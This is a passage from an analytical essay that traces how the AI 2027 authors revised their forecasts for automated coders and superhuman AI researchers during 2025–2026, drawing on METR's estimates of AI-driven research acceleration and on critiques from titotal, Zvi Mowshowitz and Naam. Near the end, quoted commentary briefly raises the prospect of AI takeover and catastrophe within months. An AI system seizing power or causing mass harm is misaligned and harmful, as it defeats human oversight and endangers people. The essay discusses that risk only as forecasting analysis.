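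Cotra also warns that the acceleration could compound, since better models would speed up the researchers further. Her naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the last step of her argument weakens that extrapolation, because AI's help has to grow quickly even to keep progress at twice the old pace. Progress will keep speeding up only if AI improves faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find.

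A single ratio between two periods can't show whether progress is compounding. METR did see signs that some growth rates had risen again recently, and dprkay suspects that Anthropic's acceleration was about 1.5x for much of 2026 and reached 2x only later in the year. Compounding would produce a steepening trend like this, but dprkay admits that the pattern could also be noise, since there are so few models and the errors are so large.

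## How the AI 2027 authors changed their forecasts

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their forecasts to later dates during 2025, then to earlier ones during 2026. The table gives each forecaster's median date for a milestone at the time. The figures up to January 2026 come mostly from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, and the later ones come from the group's updates of April, August and November 2026.

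| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | TED-AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | TED-AI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | TED-AI | Around 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | TED-AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| April 2026 | TED-AI | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
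| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

The milestone changes from one update to the next, so two dates are comparable only if they are for the same milestone. Between January and April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his forecasts for both TED-AI and the Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier. Comparing his January date for TED-AI ("December 2030") with his April date for the Automated Coder ("mid-2028") would wrongly suggest a change of two and a half years.

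The authors have also changed the conditions of their forecasts. Since August 2026 they have forecast what would happen if AI development went as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, they were unclear about whether their forecasts allowed for delays such as government intervention. Their supplements implied that the forecasts did, but some of the authors explicitly assumed there would be no such delays.

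### The April 2025 model

Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 since December 2022, but he moved it to 2028 in February 2025. He did so mainly because Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had convinced him that an AI could get top scores on the benchmarks and still be some way from doing real work at a lab. When the scenario came out in April, he still thought 2027 was the most likely year, and the launch post on Astral Codex Ten had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

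The timelines model published with the scenario had two versions. The first predicted when AI would max out RE-Bench, then added the time needed to go from there to an AI that could handle real tasks at a leading company. The second, called time-horizon extension, extrapolated METR's time-horizon trend until the horizon was long enough for a Superhuman Coder (SC). The authors gave 45% weight to a curve in which each doubling of the horizon took less time than the last.

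The choice of curve makes a large difference to the forecast. The table compares a steady trend with one in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Both start with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months, and neither includes any help from AI.

| Horizon needed for an SC | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | September 2028 | July 2027 |
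| One working year | January 2030 | End of 2027 |

Requiring a time horizon of a year instead of a month delays the superhuman coder by 16 months on the steady trend, but by only five on the accelerating curve. On that curve, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would therefore take 4.5/0.1 = 45 months in total, so the curve passes every possible horizon by the end of 2028. The date would be the same if AI had started from a horizon of 15 seconds.

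The two versions gave median dates of 2027 and 2028 for SC. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he thought the model might be conceptually flawed or leave out something important. He added a year to get his TED-AI date of 2031.

### titotal's critique and the authors' reply

In June 2025 a forum writer known as titotal published a critique that called the timeline models bad. titotal argued that the authors had put too much weight on the accelerating curve, that many other curves fit the same few data points, and that the model gave implausible results for past years. titotal also wrote that people should not base life decisions on a model without strong conceptual or empirical support.

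The authors answered at length in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, shortly before they released a new model. They agreed that many curves fit the data and that the model had fitted the past badly, which they blamed largely on a bug in the code. With the bug fixed, the accelerating curve matched past horizons much better and the steady one worse. The authors admitted that this was luck, since they had not checked the model against the past before publishing.

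The AI 2027 authors paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for finding mistakes. Fixing these, along with a few other improvements, moved the time-horizon version's median date for a superhuman coder (SC) from August 2027 to November 2029, using Lifland's settings. The chance of an SC by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Nine months of the delay came from fixing one error that titotal found, in which the code miscalculated how much AI would speed up research in the years before the SC.

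The authors consider corrections of this size normal in a young field. They cite a well-known takeoff model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which fixing one error moved the median date for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030. This is a fair point, but it also shows how little anyone should rely on a single run of such a model. The original median was 28 months away in April 2025, and the corrections nearly doubled that to 55 months. Lifland had put his own median later than the model's partly to allow for mistakes like these, but he moved his TED-AI date by two years in July 2025 because of the corrections and METR's finding that AI had slowed developers down.

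The authors defended the accelerating curve and said they should have given it more than 45%. Their main argument was that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. A trend with a constant doubling time never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible, the doublings must speed up at some point. They also argued that very long tasks have more in common with each other than short ones do. Going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks may take new specialised knowledge, whereas going from 1,000 years to 2,000 mostly takes more of the same skill at planning and noticing mistakes.

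The early dates depended on the curve bending before 2027, but the argument from infinity shows only that it has to bend eventually. The argument about planning is more relevant to the near future, but a commenter on the reply asked how the authors could know that tasks of 12 or 48 hours don't require abilities that shorter tasks never test. That question is hard to answer without measuring AI on tasks of that length.

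Other readers took positions in between. *The practical value of flawed models* agreed with much of the critique. Its author had set the chance of an accelerating curve to about zero when experimenting with the code, but still thought flawed models can be useful. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* thanked titotal for the substance and objected to the word "bad" in the title.

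Lifland defends using such models on the grounds that people can't avoid guessing. For example, someone deciding whether to go to law school pays a high cost now for a benefit spread over a career. Ignoring AI because its future is speculative means assuming that AI will change little before the degree pays off. This is a good reason to make an explicit estimate, but it doesn't show that this model's estimate was better than a rough guess.

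### The December 2025 model

In December 2025, AI Futures Project replaced its separate timelines and takeoff models with a single model that runs from the present through full automation of coding to superintelligence. The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old timelines model had, in significant part because the authors now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

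The model uses effective compute, the computing power used for training, adjusted upward when better algorithms get more out of the same chips. As effective compute grows, AI agents take over more of the coding, which speeds up research and makes effective compute grow even faster. The model uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an AC would need.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that AI companies are 60 months of unaided research away from an AC. If AI makes research twice as fast on average along the way, they need 30 months. If it makes research only 1.25 times as fast, they need 48. A lower estimate of the early speedup can therefore move the authors' forecast a year and a half later, even if they haven't changed their view of how hard coding is to automate.

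Lifland's own forecasts were about a year and a half later than the model's for the AC and about a year and a half earlier for TED-AI, because the model left out AI's help with designing chips and automating the wider economy.

The new dates led to headlines about a delayed apocalypse. In January 2026, AI Futures Project published its clarification in response to articles in The Guardian, The Independent and other papers. Some articles implied that the authors had once been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027. Several compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median year from the new model, which exaggerates the change because medians are later than modes. The model's website showed results for Lifland's settings by default, and some journalists reported these as Kokotajlo's view.

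The change is smaller when medians are compared. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for TED-AI moved by roughly two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. The authors accepted some of the blame because they had not displayed their old medians or their new most likely year very prominently. In both April and January, they thought that AGI might come soon and that nobody could confidently name the year.

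### Earlier dates in April 2026

Three months later, in the April update, Kokotajlo and colleagues revised their forecasts again, this time to earlier dates. Kokotajlo's AC median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

Their main reason was that coding agents had improved faster over the previous three to five months than they had expected. METR's time horizons, which they still considered the best single piece of evidence about coding, had kept growing rapidly. Claude Code had reached over $2.5B in annualized revenue nine months after its release, and Anthropic's total revenue was still growing about tenfold a year.

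They also used their grading of the scenario. In the story, the SC arrives 23 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would take 23/0.65 ≈ 35 months and arrive in March 2028, close to Kokotajlo's new median. Finally, some company researchers whom the authors respect had kept predicting early automation of AI research, in private as well as in public. The authors gave this only a little weight because many other researchers expect it later.

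### A date from the growth of coding uplift

By August 2026 the authors were less confident in using time horizons to forecast the AC date. They could not say what horizon an AC would have, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people who disagreed about the accelerating curve got very different dates from the same data. AI Futures Project therefore added two other ways to estimate the date, one based on revenue and one based on coding uplift, which it preferred.

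The simple version of the uplift method tracks uplift minus 1, so that no effect counts as zero. It assumes that this quantity doubles at regular intervals until it reaches the level of an AC. Kokotajlo's median guesses were a coding uplift of 2x in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20x for an AC. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

log₂(19/1) ≈ 4.2 doublings, and 4.2 × 5 ≈ 21 months.

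That leads to May 2028. The next table changes one guess at a time.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift for an AC | Date of the AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | May 2028 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | September 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | November 2027 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | April 2030 |

The threshold of 20x is the vaguest of the three numbers, but it affects the forecast least. Raising it to 32x, the median value in the group's full model, would delay the AC by only four months. Lowering the present uplift to 1.04x, the lower estimate from METR's second trial, would delay it by almost two years. Kokotajlo treated that estimate as roughly a lower bound.

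The doubling time came from surveys of Anthropic's staff. A typical answer was 1.25x for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the average was 4x for Claude Mythos Preview seven months later. The gain over 1x therefore grew from 0.25 to 3, about 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. Because Mythos Preview was ahead of the usual trend, the authors lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who sensed slower growth.

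A constant bias in the answers would not affect this calculation, but the two surveys are hard to compare. The first figure is the median answer from some of the heaviest users of Claude Code, and the second is a geometric mean from a larger Slack poll. If the trend starts instead from the 1.5x that staff reported in August 2025, the gain doubles about every three months, before any correction for Mythos Preview.

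The revenue method assumed that the leading company's revenue would keep growing tenfold with every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The authors then guessed how much a company would earn when it first had an AC, and assumed that revenue growth would slow from tenfold a year to between fivefold and sevenfold. The method has the advantage of using real sales, but revenue also depends on profit margins and on how many chips a company sets aside for customers.

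Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and he became somewhat more confident. He and his colleagues acknowledged that they might have chosen their guesses to fit what they already believed, though they had tried to make them before looking at the results. Lifland, however, had seen the simple uplift model's output before he set his own numbers for it.

In the full model the doublings get shorter as AI speeds up research, so Kokotajlo's final median of November 2027 was six months earlier than the simple calculation gave. Charts in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* show that he gave an 80% chance that the AC would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's 80% range was June 2027 to October 2070. Brendan Halstead, a co-author publishing his own forecast for the first time, had a median of January 2029 and a range of January 2027 to January 2050.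 Kokotajlo's forecast is much easier to prove wrong than his colleagues' because his range is so much narrower.

### From METR's report to a 1.7x acceleration

Five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues released an update in a hurry and warned that it might contain modelling errors. They estimated that AI was now progressing 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate.

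METR's central estimates are that the pace doubled and that about 80% of the increase was due to AI, which gives 1.8x. The slightly lower figure of 1.7x follows if the 80% applies to METR's narrower estimate of 1.9x from benchmark scores, since 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7. It also follows if AI's share is applied as an exponent, since 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7. The difference is small compared with METR's range of 1.3x to 3x for the overall acceleration.

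The authors concluded that Anthropic was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. A pace of 1.7x in November 2026 would match April 2027 in the scenario, a month after the superhuman coder (SC) appears. In August, three months earlier, they had estimated that the real world was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. Research can hardly have changed that much in three months, so most of the difference comes from what the authors had learned.

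The story's published multipliers suggest a smaller lead. If half of progress comes from algorithms, as in the scenario, an overall pace of 1.7x requires algorithms to improve 2 × 1.7 − 1 = 2.4 times as fast. The story passes that level around January 2027, a lead of about two months. Training time may explain part of the gap, because a better algorithm doesn't produce a better model until someone trains one. The authors added this step to their forecasting model in August.

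The lead also depends on which value in METR's range is correct. At the low end, AI accounts for a pace of about 1.24x, which the story reaches in early 2026, so Anthropic would be more than half a year behind the story. At the high end, Anthropic would be several months ahead.

### The extrapolations behind a 2027 date for SAR

Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).

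| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Research taste keeps improving at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Staff estimates of their own speed keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation keeps changing as before | Late 2027 |
| Each ECI point adds more and more uplift | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model of a software-only takeoff | Some time in 2027 |
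| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first method is the most informative because it assumes so little. It extrapolates the past year's improvement in research taste in a straight line, with no further speedup from automation. Allowing for uncertainty about the inputs changes the date by two months. Someone who rejects the idea of an intelligence explosion could still accept this calculation if they trust METR's estimate of the recent pace and the authors' guess about how much taste a SAR needs.

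Uplift must have been growing by a larger factor with each ECI point, and the fourth method assumes that this factor will keep rising. The resulting date is December 2027 if staff were right about their past speed. If AI gave no meaningful help a year earlier, the whole speedup is recent, so the growth is steeper and the date is July 2027.

For the last method, the authors ran the group's existing model thousands of times with different settings and discarded every run that didn't reach an acceleration of 1.7x in November 2026. The median date for SAR in the remaining runs is February 2027. When the authors also required an acceleration of 1.2x in May 2026, the dates were later, because AI's contribution grew more gradually in the runs that met both conditions.

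The February date is hard to believe because in the typical surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher at the company in September, while METR found that AI at Anthropic still worked mainly as an assistant. There is some evidence on the other side. In August, Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which tests research taste. Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in those tests, though on tasks with checkable answers. But the forecasting model seldom produces the observed speedup, and in the few runs where it does, it may do so for the wrong reason.

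Most of the methods also depend on METR's report or on Anthropic's figures about its own staff and models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent studies would provide. If METR's estimate is too high, several of the dates would be too early.

All the authors now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. Their estimates of the chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. They think companies are not on track to make a SAR safe, so they called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If companies did pause and no SAR existed at the end of 2027, that would not refute the forecast, though it might be hard to agree on how much of a slowdown counts as substantial.

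### Why the August model missed the acceleration

Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the fastest of the three, the August model had implied less than a 4% chance of an acceleration of 1.7x or more by November. The authors looked for an explanation in both the model's settings and its structure. They called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions.

One of their top candidate explanations is about how coding uplift changes as AI gets close to an automated coder (AC). Their model depends on an assumption about how difficulty is distributed across coding tasks. If a few very hard tasks remain long after AI can do the rest, people still have to spend time on them, and uplift grows slowly. If AI becomes able to do the last tasks at almost the same time, uplift can rise sharply shortly before full automation. Anthropic might have been closer to an AC in August than the authors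 thought, or uplift might rise more steeply just before an AC than they assumed.

Some other possible causes were already apparent in August. Halstead had noted that the model's inputs dated from December 2025 and that he had since come to expect companies to spend more on chips. The inputs also did not account precisely for a rumoured backlog of unused gains from pre-training, which might have pushed progress in 2026 above the trend. If that backlog explains much of Anthropic's acceleration, the fast pace may not last, and METR would have attributed too much of the acceleration to AI.

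The miss also concerns the speedup before full automation, the same quantity that caused the earlier revisions. titotal found a bug in how the first model calculated this speedup. The December 2025 model gave later dates largely because it assumed a smaller speedup, and METR's first trial had also pushed the authors toward later dates. The November update moved the dates earlier again because METR reported a larger speedup. The authors' views about what an AC or a SAR must be able to do changed much less.

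### Evidence or mood

A forecaster who moves from 2028 to 2030 and then to 2027 in 19 months could be accused of following the news. Others in the field made similar swings in 2025 and 2026. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host, described how early dates for transformative AI became widespread in the field after OpenAI's first reasoning models, and how forecasts then moved to later dates than before in the second half of 2025. He asked whether these shifts reflected evidence or just changes in mood.

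A forecaster who can predict the direction of the next revision should make it now, so good forecasts should move both ways, and a change of direction is not in itself a sign of bad forecasting. By that standard, Lifland's earlier record is more worrying than his recent one. His AGI median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, from 2060 to 2031, which suggests that he was reacting too slowly. Despite six years of surprises, Kokotajlo's median has stayed within a fairly narrow range since November 2020, between 2027 and the end of 2030.

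The size of the latest revision is harder to defend or attack, because it depends on how far one trusts METR's estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a 10% chance to a fast world, in which an acceleration of 1.7x by November 2026 has a 30% chance, and a 90% chance to a slow world, in which it has a 1% chance. The forecaster would expect such an acceleration only about 4% of the time. After seeing it, the chance of the fast world should rise to

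(0.1 × 0.30) / (0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 77%.

If the measurement can go wrong, so that a report of such an acceleration appears 10% of the time even when there is none, the same report raises the chance of the fast world only to about 27%. Someone who thinks METR's team could see enough to avoid that kind of mistake can reasonably make a large revision, but readers who can't see the redacted evidence have good reason to revise less.

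In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) agreed with the direction of the update but put the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat under 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028. He worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, and said plans should also work if it takes longer.

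He complained mainly that the revision came too late. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a similar acceleration for months, and he asked what people had expected METR to find. The authors could answer that companies have reasons to exaggerate, so an outside assessment deserves more weight than their own claims. But METR worked largely from Anthropic's data, and Anthropic had already reported an acceleration of at least 1.5x in September. A forecaster who gave that report some weight would have had less to revise in November.

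Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted Kokotajlo as "scared, sad, and angry". It also quoted Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very many people or the government would be overthrown. The magazine described such near dates as an outlier and reported that even among people who fear an AI takeover, most expect the extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months.

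The most detailed critical reply came from Naam, who compared the group's curves with records of real work. The original scenario's graph showed AI by now completing tasks that take people months. Naam estimates that these tasks are more than 100 times longer than the real research tasks AI can complete at OpenAI and Google. He accepts that exponential growth can close this gap, since a factor of 100 is about seven doublings. But he finds that the length of real-world tasks OpenAI's models can complete grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply.

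Those figures are strong evidence against the April 2025 model, which extrapolated time horizons directly. They matter less for the November forecasts, because the authors had by then stopped relying mainly on horizons and used measures of research speed. Still, a SAR would have to complete long research projects without human help. If AI still needs help with most tasks that take a few hours, it will have to improve a lot in 2027 to do that.

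In September, before METR's report, Naam had made a separate argument in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* about what follows full automation. He calculated that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to keep itself going, but added that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same. If he is right, a SAR could still arrive in 2027, since the straight-line extrapolation of research taste needs no feedback loop, but TED-AI would probably take longer to follow than the authors expect, because they count on the SAR to speed up the remaining work.
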